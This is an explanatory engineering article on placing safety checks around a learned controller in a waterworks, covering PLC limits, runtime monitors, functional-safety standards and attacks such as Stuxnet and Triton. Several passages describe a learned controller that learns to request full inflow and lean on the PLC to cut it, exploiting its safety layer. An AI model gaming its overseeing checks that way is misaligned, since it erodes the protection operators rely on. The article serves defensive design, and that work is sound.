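In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how one computer could safely serve people with different security clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that security must be complete. A malicious user needs only one unguarded route, so guarding most of them achieves little. This work led to the reference monitor, a component that examines every attempt by a program to reach protected data. Programs must not be able to bypass the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

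Saltzer and Schroeder turned similar ideas into design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, and economy of mechanism requires the protection to be as simple and small as possible. Errors in a protection mechanism go unnoticed in normal use because users seldom attempt what it forbids, so people have to inspect the mechanism line by line. Plants have the same difficulty, since a broken check and a working one look identical in the records if the tank's water never comes near 5.0 m.

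Under complete mediation, the tank's safety check sits in the PLC, after the mode switch has chosen whether to use the value from the operator, the learned controller or the fallback. A check on the learned controller's register alone would miss an operator's typing error, such as 0.5 instead of 0.05.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, lists complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive" in computing, unlike the rule that each user should have as few privileges as possible. Complete mediation is easier to achieve in a plant, because the tank has only one pump, whose speed signal arrives on one wire, while a general-purpose computer holds millions of objects.

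A second argument concerns errors rather than intruders. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the end-to-end argument, which is that only the endpoints have enough information to perform some functions completely. One example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check for errors on every link, but a disk, a memory chip or the software at either end can still damage the file. The program therefore has to read back the finished copy, calculate its checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) and compare it with the original's. With better links, the program has to repeat the copy less often, but they are not needed for a correct result.

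"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked each message on every hop between gateways, the computers that join local networks. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but the data had no protection inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the files' owners had to check them by hand against old printed listings.

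The tank's wrong scale factor is the same type of failure. TLS would deliver the faulty value to the PLC unaltered, and only a check after the PLC's conversion can test the flow the pump will receive.

Saltzer and colleagues also distinguish delivering a message from carrying out the action it requests. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed every delivery, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiver had acted. In the tank, a reply that the register holds 250 confirms only delivery. The flow meter shows whether the pump responded, and the level sensor shows whether that had the expected effect.

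### Where the comparison with computer security fails

In computer security, refusal is the safe default. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder also count preventing legitimate use as a security violation, but a person locked out of a file can usually wait.

When a PLC rejects a command, the previous command normally stays in force. Suppose the tank is at 4.0 m with the pump at full flow, and the learned controller sends a command for 0.1 m³/s. The PLC rejects it because it has no timestamp. The pump continues at full flow and the water passes 5.0 m after 167 seconds, although the rejected command would have prevented this.

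The PLC could instead accept any command to reduce inflow, even from a doubtful source, and apply the full set of tests only to increases. That rule suits a nearly full tank, but when the level is falling after a main bursts, a false command to reduce inflow is the dangerous one. The PLC therefore has to determine from the level which direction is safe before setting how strictly to test a command.

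Stopping the equipment is not always the right response either. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, notes that a walking robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride. It also describes the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 removes power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 makes a controlled stop but keeps the power on. A pump on a long pipeline may need a controlled stop, because a sudden one can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipe.

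The end-to-end argument is limited here because a waterworks cannot undo an overflow, whereas a program can resend a file that fails its check after the transfer. The tank's main check therefore has to come after the last step that can alter the command but before the water responds. Comparing the level with the prediction afterwards is still useful, but only for catching a fault before it does more damage.

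The biggest difference is that permission to open a file depends mainly on who is asking, which rarely changes within five minutes, but the safety of an inflow depends on the water level, which can rise by 1.8 m in that time. Programmers call this general problem the gap between time of check and time of use, and in a plant engineers can calculate its size.

### The time between the check and its effect

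A check has to leave enough room for everything that can happen before a later command takes effect:

required margin = fastest rise × (data age + transport + hold period + actuator response)

Suppose commands take 20 seconds to reach the PLC. If the sender's data are fresh, the total is 0 + 20 + 300 + 10 = 330 seconds. At 0.006 m/s the water can rise by 1.98 m in that time, so the sender can approve full inflow at 3.0 m, but only just.

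If the level reading is 60 seconds old, the pump may have been running at full flow since the measurement. Full flow could then last 390 seconds in total and raise the water by 2.34 m. If the sender doesn't allow for this, a tank that appears to be at 3.0 m could, without intervention, reach 5.34 m, which is above the trip level. The independent system would stop the pump, and the plant would lose its supply because of a command that had passed its check.

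| Check | Total time | Required margin | Highest reading that permits full inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, fresh data | 330 s | 1.98 m | 3.02 m |
| Sender, data 60 s old | 390 s | 2.34 m | 2.66 m |
| PLC, every second | 11 s | 0.066 m | 4.93 m |

The earlier five-minute rule was based only on the hold period and would have permitted full inflow up to 3.2 m. These margins are for full inflow, and requests for less inflow need smaller ones.

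Most of the difference in the table comes from the hold period. The PLC needs so little room because it can change the command a second later. A sender that rechecked the level every second and could replace its own command during a hold period would need 20 + 1 + 10 = 31 seconds, or 0.19 m. That is a large improvement without moving the check, but it depends on a working network. If the network failed, the PLC's 30-second watchdog, described earlier, would cut the flow when the last useful measurement was 50 seconds old. Adding the 10 seconds the pump takes to stop gives 60 seconds, or 0.36 m, and even this figure depends on protection in the PLC.

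The local check also depends less on assumptions about demand. The level rises by at most 0.006 m/s only while consumers draw 0.2 m³/s. If they stop, full inflow raises it at 0.01 m/s. A check at the sender would then need a margin of 3.3 m, so it could permit full inflow only below 1.7 m, and the tank would spend much of its time filling slowly. The PLC would need a margin of only 0.11 m. Engineers can therefore easily plan for zero demand when the check is in the PLC, but would be tempted to assume it never happens when the check is at the sender.

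Commands can arrive at a high rate and still be based on old data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that computes a batch of commands in 100 milliseconds and then carries out one every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second. The observation behind the first command is 100 milliseconds old, and its age rises to 120 milliseconds for the second command and 140 for the third.

Their remedy is to let each batch of commands expire unless the system checks it again. In the tank, the PLC's 30-second limit on the age of the data has a similar effect, because it enforces what the sender had assumed. The PLC blocks the command based on the minute-old reading before it reaches the pump. Since the age of the data and the transport time can't add up to more than 30 seconds, the sender can use a fixed margin of 0.006 × (30 + 300 + 10) = 2.04 m.

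#### Barrier functions under sampling and delay

The same problem affects the barrier filter, which lets the inflow rise to 0.2 + 50γ(5 − L) m³/s at level L. Gao and colleagues warn that guarantees proved for continuous control don't automatically apply to commands that a plant holds or receives late. For the tank, γ determines how long a command can safely be held.

If the filter's command is held for T seconds, the distance to the limit can shrink from 5 − L to (1 − γT)(5 − L). The level is sure to stay within the limit only if γT is at most 1. With γ = 0.01 per second, a command can therefore be held for up to 100 seconds. A five-minute hold is three times that long, which explains the overshoot in the earlier example from 4.8 m. Setting γ to 1/300 per second prevents the overshoot and gives exactly the five-minute rule.

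Delay has a different effect. Suppose the filter recalculates continuously, but each flow responds to a level measured τ seconds earlier. The distance to the limit, e, then follows

de/dt = −γ e(t − τ)

When a tank fills from well below its 5.0 m limit, the level approaches the limit without passing it as long as γτ is below about 0.37, which for γ = 0.01 means a delay of up to 37 seconds. With a 60-second delay, the water peaks at about 5.07 m before it settles. Engineers can add 0.36 m, the most the water can rise during that delay, to every reading, which keeps the tank below its limit but stops it filling at 4.64 m. Alternatively, the filter can predict the present level from the commands already on their way, which recovers most of the lost space if its model is right.

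The barrier also depends on what the command controls. Gao and colleagues note that a limit on a robot's position is simpler to enforce through speed than through motor torque. Speed changes position directly, whereas torque changes speed first, so the filter needs a more complicated barrier. In the tank, the flow setpoint changes the level directly. A filter inside the pump's drive would have to account for how motor torque changes the flow in order to limit the water level. The latest practical place for the tank's filter is therefore the last point where the command is still a flow.

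### Enforcing the limit in or beside the PLC

A PLC that runs ten scans a second has 100 milliseconds for all the work in each scan. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes the watchdog that aborts a scan when the program exceeds its time budget. A safety check that sometimes runs long could therefore halt the controller. Comparing a level with a limit takes almost no time, but a 30-minute simulation, like the one for the distillation column, should not run inside a scan.

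This simplicity makes verification easier. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) presents a tool that translates a PLC program into an endless loop. Each pass takes a new snapshot of the inputs, which may have any value, while timers and counters keep their contents from one pass to the next. The tool then tries to prove that a safety property holds after every possible pass, however long the program runs. For the tank, the property could be that a level reading above 4.93 m always leads to an output that stops the pump.

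Such a proof covers the program but not how the water behaves. *HyPLC* (2019) partly addresses this by modeling the physical process and the duration of a scan, so that a safety property proved for the model also holds for the PLC's code. The result still depends on the accuracy of the physical model, and if a sensor read 20 cm low, even a verified program would act on the wrong water level.

A safety check in a PLC's control program is also reliable only while the program is still the one that engineers verified, because an attacker who can change the program can delete the check. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, write that anyone with network or USB access can typically alter a PLC's running code. The Stuxnet worm did this to the controllers of nuclear centrifuges at Natanz in Iran.

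Several researchers have therefore put the check in separate hardware beside the PLC. Lanotte and colleagues credit McLaughlin with a mechanism that examines the PLC's commands on their way to the actuators. Mohan and others proposed a monitor that looks for departures from safe behaviour. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) explains that this design transfers control of the plant to a safety controller when the monitor detects a departure. An output module with its own processor could perform a similar check, since it is the last electronic device before the pump's drive.

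Lanotte and colleagues place a small device, which they call a secure proxy, between each PLC and everything it communicates with. Engineers describe the correct order of sensor readings, messages and commands, and an algorithm turns the description into a monitor. At each step the monitor can do one of three things:

- let the PLC's action through,
- suppress it,
- insert an action that the PLC should have taken but did not.

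In a plant, the ability to insert commands matters because a tampered PLC could flood the tank by never sending the command to stop the pump. A device that could only block commands could not prevent this.

They prove that their monitors leave correct behaviour unchanged, prevent incorrect behaviour and never deadlock the controller. They tested the method on a simulated water-treatment plant, with its PLC programs running on Raspberry Pi computers and the monitors on separate programmable chips, and infected the PLCs with five pieces of malware. Even with simulated water, this test is closer to a waterworks than the drones and pendulums in most research on safety filters.

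Lanotte and colleagues assume in their proofs that the proxy has no internet or USB connection and that nobody can reconfigure it while it runs. They also exclude attacks on the sensors and their signals. The design therefore protects against a bad command from a learned controller or a hacked PLC, but not against a false water-level reading.

Operators may want to widen a learned controller's range as they gain confidence in it. The ban on reconfiguring the proxy still allows most such changes, because the permitted range for ordinary operation can be set in the supervisory software or the PLC. The proxy enforces limits that depend on the height of the tank and the speed of the pump, so they change only when someone rebuilds the tank or replaces the pump.

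Anderson was sceptical of security added to an existing system, and a box wired in beside a 15-year-old PLC is such an addition. The box avoids the most serious part of his objection if every command to the pump must pass through it. If the drive also accepts commands over a fieldbus, the objection applies again, because those commands can bypass the box.

### What an early check can do

A PLC that checks only the present level will miss some dangers. Suppose the utility expects the outflow to reach 0.6 m³/s for half an hour in the morning. Even at full inflow the tank loses 0.1 m³ a second, which lowers the level by 3.6 m over the half hour, so the level must be at least 3.6 m when the peak begins. The PLC would accept a level of 2.5 m at dawn, and by the time its low-level alarm sounded, the pump could no longer keep up. Software with a demand forecast could have rejected a command for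 low inflow hours earlier.

Limits that span several machines also require a check that uses data from all of them. Suppose two tanks draw on one main that can deliver 0.7 m³/s. Each tank's PLC permits its own pump 0.5 m³/s, so both pumps running at their limits would need 1.0 m³/s. Engineers could cap each pump at 0.35 m³/s, but then neither tank could fill quickly while the other was idle. A check in the supervisory layer can divide the supply between the tanks according to need.

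A learned controller trained with the PLC's limits might also start filling the tank earlier at a moderate rate, whereas one trained without them would request full inflow late and the PLC would cut it.

Even so, an early check can't replace the late one. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's plan can pass every test and then become unsafe because an object slips or a person walks in. Checks on a plan are valid only while their assumptions hold, so each command still needs checking when the robot carries it out.

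Saltzer and colleagues argue that if the endpoint guarantees a correct result, an earlier check is a way to improve performance. How strict to make it then depends on its benefits and drawbacks. If the sender alone has to guarantee the tank's limit, it can permit full inflow only up to about 3.0 m. With a reliable check in the PLC, it could permit full inflow at 4.0 m and let the PLC cut the flow two and a half minutes later. The tank would fill faster, but its safety during those minutes would depend entirely on the PLC and the trip. How far to relax the sender's check therefore depends on how much the plant's operators trust both.

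### When the controller doesn't know it was overruled

A learned controller that doesn't read back the active setpoint can learn the wrong effects of its commands, and the error can be large when the correction comes late in the command path. Suppose the water is at 4.8 m, the controller requests 0.5 m³/s, and the PLC cuts this to 0.233 m³/s. The level rises by 0.2 m in five minutes. A controller that retrains on its own requests would learn that the full 0.5 m³/s adds 0.2 m in that time, when it would add 1.8 m, so its next plans for a half-empty tank would be badly wrong.

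Correcting one command can also make another unsafe. Suppose the learned controller also sets the chlorine dose for the incoming water. It plans for a flow of 0.5 m³/s and commands 0.5 grams of chlorine per second, which gives 1 milligram per litre. If the PLC reduces the flow to 0.233 m³/s but leaves the dose alone, the concentration more than doubles, even though both resulting commands are within their own limits. The PLC should either treat the flow and dose as one command or calculate the dose from the measured flow.

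After a correction, the PLC should return the active setpoint and the limit that caused the correction, so that the controller doesn't send the same rejected request every five minutes.

The controller can also infer from such reports exactly where the PLC intervenes. Without the training penalty described earlier, it may learn to request full inflow every time, because this fills the tank fastest, and rely on the PLC to stop the pump.

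### When the layers disagree

Google's data centres used two layers, and Gamble and Gao explain that the local check kept operators in control of the boundaries. A tank with all four positions in use might work as follows:

1. The learned controller receives the limits as inputs and plans within them.
2. The sender checks the plan against the demand forecast and the capacity of the main.
3. The PLC refuses old commands, compares the level with the limit every second and stops the pump at 4.89 m, which leaves room for a sudden loss of demand.
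4. The independent system cuts the power at 5.3 m.

The layers will sometimes reach different verdicts, and the pattern helps to locate the fault.

| Sender | PLC | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Rejects the command on arrival | Wrong unit, old data or two versions of a limit | Follow the PLC and raise an alarm |
| Approves | Cuts the flow some minutes later | Demand fell, or the forecast was wrong | Follow the PLC; investigate if it happens often |
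| Rejects | Would have approved | A forecast or plant-wide limit that the PLC lacks | Follow the sender |
| Demands a minimum inflow | Enforces a lower maximum | The limits conflict | Apply an order of priority agreed in advance |

In the first three rows, the stricter verdict wins. That rule doesn't work when one layer requires more water and another requires less. Suppose firefighters need the tank to stay above 2 m, and the sender requires an inflow of at least 0.3 m³/s, but the PLC limits inflow to 0.25 m³/s because of pipe repairs. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the pipe or the fire supply takes priority, because the conflict could occur when nobody is available to decide.

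Many disagreements come from limits stored in two places. If a technician lowers the PLC's limit to 4.5 m for maintenance and nobody updates the sender, the learned controller will keep planning for a higher tank level than the PLC allows. It is safer to keep the master copy in the PLC and have the sender read it before each decision. The sender may apply a stricter limit but should not be able to loosen the PLC's.

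The limits also need space between them. The PLC acts at 4.89 m and the trip at 5.3 m, so the water can rise a little past the first limit without the trip cutting the power. If both acted at 5.0 m, ordinary waves could trip the pump, and operators who see needless trips every week are likely to look for a way to disable the system.

### Who hosts the check when someone else owns the controller?

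In the examples so far, one company has owned the whole command path. In power grids, several companies often each own part of it. An aggregator, a company that operates thousands of small devices together, may control a household battery using software from the battery's manufacturer. The wires belong to a distribution network operator, which has to keep voltages and power flows within limits.

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting conflict between equipment owners and the network operator. Owners want to install better controllers because they benefit from them. The operator must keep the supply reliable and tends to assume the worst about any new device. It cannot test thousands of controllers one by one, and manufacturers may refuse to disclose how theirs work.

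Researchers have proposed several ways for the operator to impose safeguards:

- **Simulate the aggregator.** The operator predicts how the aggregator will behave and checks the result against the network's limits. This requires information that the aggregator may want to keep secret.
- **Model the devices.** The operator needs no knowledge of the control strategy but has to model customers' batteries, thermostats and heating systems. It may not want that work.
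- **Set an operating envelope.** The operator calculates a range of power within which the network stays safe, whatever the devices inside it do. The aggregator stays within the range by its own methods.

An envelope keeps the controller secret, but it wastes capacity. Suppose a cable can carry 100 kW from a street of houses, where two aggregators each control 80 kW of batteries. The operator can give each an envelope of 50 kW without knowing anything else about either. If one aggregator's batteries are empty, the other still has to stop at 50 kW, and half the cable's capacity goes unused. The operator could reassign the spare capacity if the aggregators disclosed their plans. Papalia and colleagues list the minimum information the parties must exchange as an open problem. Dividing the capacity fairly is also difficult because a house at the far end of a cable usually affects the voltage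 more than one near the transformer.

Envelopes divide the safety check between two positions. The network operator calculates the limit early, because only it can see the whole network, and the aggregator or the device applies it late. The operator may not be able to rely on a check that runs on someone else's computer. Moors argues in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that trust is important in deciding whether a function belongs at the endpoints or elsewhere. By that criterion, an aggregator's promise to stay within 50 kW is weaker protection than a meter and switch that the network operator controls at the connection point.

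The same division suits a waterworks that buys learned control as a cloud service. The supplier can keep its policy secret and run whatever checks it likes, while the utility keeps the limits in its own PLC and gives the supplier no right to change them. The utility can then limit what the policy can do to the tank without having to understand the policy.

The harm such limits might do to the wider system is harder to judge. Grid operators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are considering them, but Papalia and colleagues find little research on how the limits would work with existing power markets. When a large generator fails, a battery can support the grid by releasing power within seconds, but a filter that protects the local cable might block that response.

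## How independent must the last line of protection be?

The tank's trip matters only when something has gone badly wrong and the check in the PLC has missed it. The trip can help then only if it has not failed for the same reason. Safety engineers can calculate how much protection a second layer adds, and their calculations show that sharing one part, even a cheap level sensor, can cancel most of it.

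Functional safety is the discipline that deals with the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Its main standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

### What a layer of protection is worth

A layer of protection is anything that can stop a fault from becoming an accident. ManualsLib's *2.2 Risk Reduction*, from a safety controller's manual, lists ordinary control, operator supervision, alarms, the safety system, mechanical protection and relief valves, with emergency response and evacuation in case they all fail. Engineers rate a layer by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD. A trip with a PFD of 0.005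 fails on average once in 200 demands, so it makes the accidents it guards against 200 times rarer.

The PFD depends on maintenance as well as on the equipment. A trip may sit idle for years with a seized breaker that nobody has noticed. If dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test the trip every T years, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

PFD ≈ λT/2

A trip that develops a dangerous fault once a century has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 if staff test it every year and 0.01 if they test it every two years.

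According to slides by NTNU (2024), a hazard analysis sets a target for each protective function as a whole, from its sensors to its final element, such as a shutdown valve. Engineers express the target as a safety integrity level (SIL).

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
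| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that the plant needs at most once a year. For functions needed more often, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose that once a year something happens at the tank that would send water over the rim if nothing intervened. The PLC's check misses one such demand in ten. The trip, a SIL 2 function, misses one in 200. If the two fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

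1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 overflows a year

That is one overflow in 2,000 years. The figures are illustrative, but engineers do the same multiplication for real plants, and the result is wrong whenever one cause can defeat both layers.

### Why the control system earns so little credit

The 0.1 for the PLC's check comes from a limit in a safety standard, not from a measurement. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that clause 9.3 of IEC 61511 limits the ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of 10. IEC (2026) still sells the main part of that standard, from 2016 with a 2017 amendment, as the current text.

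The cap on credit makes sense because engineers retune a control system's loops, add logic and change limits as production requires, and any of these changes can break a protective function that nobody has tested for months. An owner who wants more credit has to build and manage the function as a safety system.

The standard also limits how often the control system can appear in a single accident scenario. Kenexis describes this as a two-item limit, so if the control system causes the trouble, it can provide only one protective layer. Because the tank's learned controller is part of the control system, only one check in that system can count when the controller causes the demand. The PLC's check is the obvious choice. The checks at the sender and inside the learned controller then get no credit, however useful they are in practice.

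Even the PLC's check counts only if it is independent of the cause. If the PLC fails with its output stuck at full speed, its check fails too, and the trip is the only protection left. One such failure every ten years would add 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 overflows a year, doubling the total. A spare PLC doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kenexis warns that a DCS controller on hot standby is not redundancy. One reason is that a standby controller running the same program has the same programming errors.

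Some products nevertheless run control and safety on one processor. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that software tools can help keep the two programs apart, but that their independence is then harder to demonstrate. Separation also makes the safety system easier to validate and assess. Separation matters more with a learned controller, because its supplier will probably want to update it often, and an update can't overwrite a safety trip that runs on its own processor.

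### One sensor for two layers

A second level sensor costs money and needs calibration, so an owner may be tempted to let one sensor serve both the PLC and the trip. Suppose this sensor is faulty 0.004 of the time and then reads too low. Its faults already account for part of the 0.1 and most of the 0.005. Without them, the rest of the PLC's check fails about 0.096 of the time and the rest of the trip about 0.001. The tank now overflows if the sensor fails, or if the sensor works and both of the other parts fail:

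0.004 + 0.996 × 0.096 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0041 overflows a year

This is eight times the previous rate. The check in the PLC used to make overflows ten times rarer, but it now prevents fewer than one in five, since the tank would overflow 0.005 times a year with the trip alone. Better software wouldn't help much, because the tank would still overflow 0.004 times a year with a perfect program in the PLC.

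The overflow rate is even higher if the learned controller reads the same sensor. When the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps filling a full tank and neither the PLC nor the trip reacts, so this fault alone can cause an overflow. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.004 corresponds to 0.008 dangerous faults a year, which gives about 0.008 overflows a year, or 16 times the original figure.

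Some standards prohibit this design. The text on protective systems in the ISO 13577 series on industrial furnaces, as reproduced by nlfnorm.cz, requires sensors independent of the process control system. The two systems may exchange information if this cannot compromise the protection. In the tank, the trip could send its own level reading to the PLC over a one-way link, and the PLC could raise an alarm when the two sensors' readings differ by more than 10 cm. Staff would then often find a stuck sensor long before the next yearly test.

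Separate sensors can still fail together, which engineers call a common cause failure. Both may come from the same faulty batch, ice may block both, or one technician may calibrate both with the same wrong reference. If one sensor fault in twenty affects both, the common part is 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002, and the tank overflows about 0.0007 times a year. So a second sensor of the same type restores most of the protection lost by sharing one, and a different type, such as a float switch beside a pressure sensor, restores more. According to IEC, the next edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common cause failures in its hardware part.

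Other shared parts can do the same damage as the sensor:

| Shared part | How one fault defeats both layers | A separate arrangement for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash or a bad update stops both programs | The trip has its own logic |
| Final element | The pump's drive ignores every stop signal | The trip opens a breaker in the drive's supply |
| Power supply | Both sets of logic go dead while the pump runs on | The breaker opens when the trip's circuit loses power |
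| Engineering workstation | One wrong download changes both programs | The trip has its own workstation and passwords |
| Maintenance | One technician repeats the same mistake | Different people calibrate the two sensors |
| Training data | A learned check misjudges the same rare state as the controller | The trip uses a fixed threshold |

The furnace standard has the same arrangement for power as the tank, since it allows only de-energised circuits to produce the safe state.

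### Does the learned controller change the demand?

All these figures assume one dangerous demand a year. That rate comes from experience with the old way of running the plant, and a learned controller may change it even if the safety system stays the same.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, allows for this. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it in full. It sorts uses of AI into four levels:

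- **Level A:** AI is part of the safety-related system.
- **Level B:** engineers use AI only to develop that system.
- **Level C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report's example is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.
- **Level D:** AI is outside and has no effect, because the designers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour sufficiently.

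A learned controller on separate hardware may still belong at level C, although its supplier would naturally like to claim level D and the separate hardware partly supports that claim. Suppose the old rules kept the water at 4.0 m and the learned controller keeps it at 4.8 m, to store more for the morning peak. Occasionally a fault leaves the pump at full flow for three minutes before an operator stops it, which adds 1.08 m. Starting from 4.0 m, the water would reach 5.08 m, slightly over the operating limit. Starting from 4.8 m, it would pass the rim unless the PLC or the trip acted. The fault is no more common than before, but it is now a dangerous demand, which puts this controller at level C by the report's own example.

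Optimisation favours this behaviour whenever the best operating point lies near a limit, as it did for the chilled water in the Trane buildings. But a controller that holds a level more steadily than people do, as Yokogawa reports from Yokkaichi, may reduce the demand on the safety system. Only counts of demands from before and after the change can show whether they rose or fell in a given plant.

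The table shows how much depends on the demand rate, with the PLC's check and the trip unchanged.

| Dangerous demands a year | Demands that reach the trip | Overflows a year | Trip PFD needed to stay at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |
| 365 | 36.5 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

At one demand a month, the trip would need a PFD in the SIL 3 band to keep overflows as rare as before, even though the trip itself is unchanged. Because it would act more than once a year, engineers would also have to reassess it using failures per hour instead of PFD. The total risk reduction, from 12 events a year to 0.0005, would be a factor of 24,000. Kenexis notes that IEC 61511 imposes extra requirements once instruments and controls have to reduce risk by a factor of 10,000. These requirements push the owner towards inherently safer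 designs, more diverse protection and closer calculation of the risk. For the tank, a wide overflow pipe to a safe drain might be cheaper than a SIL 3 trip.

The last row of the table describes a controller that has learned to request full inflow every day and let the PLC stop the pump. The PLC's check then ends every filling instead of catching rare faults, and the trip is the only protection left. The table probably overstates the harm, because it assumes that the PLC has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing on each demand. If the check instead breaks once and stays broken, daily use reveals the fault within a day and the staff can repair it, though the trip still has to handle that first failure.

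Operators can easily test the assumption by counting how often the PLC's check acts. If the true rate is still one a year, the probability of three or more actions in the first three months is about 0.2 percent. An operator who sees three should lower the controller's target level or redo the hazard analysis without waiting for the yearly review.

Placing a controller at level C also restricts when it may learn. In TR 5469's example scheme, AI at levels A to C should learn only during development, and only level D allows learning in operation. The Trane program, which retrained every day, would have to qualify for level D. The restriction is sensible because a controller that changes daily can change the demand rate daily, which makes an analysis from months earlier a poor guide to the current rate.

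### Should the safety function itself learn?

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists the third edition as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

An engineer's blog post, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sums up the 2010 software rules as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. On that reading, a neural network should not decide when to trip the tank's pump, which is a SIL 2 function. But the rules' entry on AI may be narrower. TR 5469 gives its title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it comes from a list of techniques for software architecture. Read strictly, it discourages using AI to correct faults in a safety program but doesn't cover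 using AI to perform the safety function. The entry is under review for the next edition. Even where a technique is "not recommended", an engineer may still use it with a documented justification.

TR 5469 divides AI technology more finely, into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with the existing standards. A simple linear function with parameters they can check by hand would qualify. Class II needs additional methods where those standards fall short. For Class III, no known set of methods can show that the risk is low enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be Class I.

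TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Engineers are meant to use it together with the existing standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. A draft of the new IEC 61508, which BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I software, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, though SILs can still apply to the hardware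 that runs it. The final wording may differ.

There are two good reasons to keep learning out of the safety function altogether. First, the tank's safety function only compares the level with 5.3 m, so there is nothing to learn. Second, it is hard to prove that a learned trip is reliable enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that its PFD is at most 0.005, engineers would need about 600 independent test demands without a failure. The tank's trip faces one real demand in ten years, so nearly all 600 would have to be simulated or staged. TR 5469 accepts such statistical evidence but notes that it depends on the test data being similar enough to what the system encounters in operation. That similarity is hardest to establish for rare accidents. A fixed threshold needs tests too, but an engineer can also confirm that the rule is correct by reading it.

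The argument for allowing learned functions starts with hazards that no threshold can detect. A camera that stops a machine when a person walks into its path has to recognise people, and nobody can write a rule for that by hand. TR 5469 acknowledges that "detect all pedestrians" is not a full specification, because someone must still decide whether it covers, say, a person in a wheelchair. But if the alternative is no protection, a detector that misses one person in ten is a large improvement. TR 5469's conditions for such uses include training that ends before installation, extra verification, and a conventional backup or an independent monitor. If the monitor is itself a learned program, its designers should vary the teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about learned models that evaluate other programs, arguing that the value of their verdicts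 is limited by how independent the models are.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the learned function can add a shutdown but never prevent one. Suppose the waterworks installs a program that monitors the pump's sound for signs of a failing bearing. It can signal for a stop, but the trip at 5.3 m works as before. If the program misses a fault, the tank is no worse off than without it, so the engineers need not claim any safety credit for it. TR 5469 places techniques like this at level C, where they clearly add risk reduction and their failure is not critical. The drawback is false alarms. A program that wrongly stops the pump six times a year interrupts the water supply each time, and in a hospital's district that could do more harm than the failing bearing.

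Safety functions that enforce limits on level, pressure and temperature should not use learned components, because conventional ones are sufficient and far easier to prove correct. Where no conventional function exists, it is reasonable to add a learned one that can trigger a shutdown but not prevent one, provided the plant can tolerate false shutdowns.

### When the failure is deliberate

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.005 assumes that faults occur at random. But an attacker who can reach both layers can deliberately make them fail at once, and no PFD describes that risk. The draft of the new IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves security measures to other standards.

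During the Stuxnet attack, operators' displays showed normal measurements while the equipment was running outside its normal range. A reading that has passed through the control system is therefore not evidence that the system is working correctly. The tank's trip needs a sensor wired directly to its own logic, and an operator who doubts the screen needs a gauge that doesn't depend on the PLC.

The Triton malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the plant's safety controllers. These were separate from the ordinary control system, as the standards advise, but intruders could still reach them. A separate controller is not independent if someone can reprogram it from the same network as the ordinary control system. The tank's owner should therefore allow changes to the trip's program only from a dedicated on-site computer, with a physical switch on the trip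 that blocks changes at all other times.

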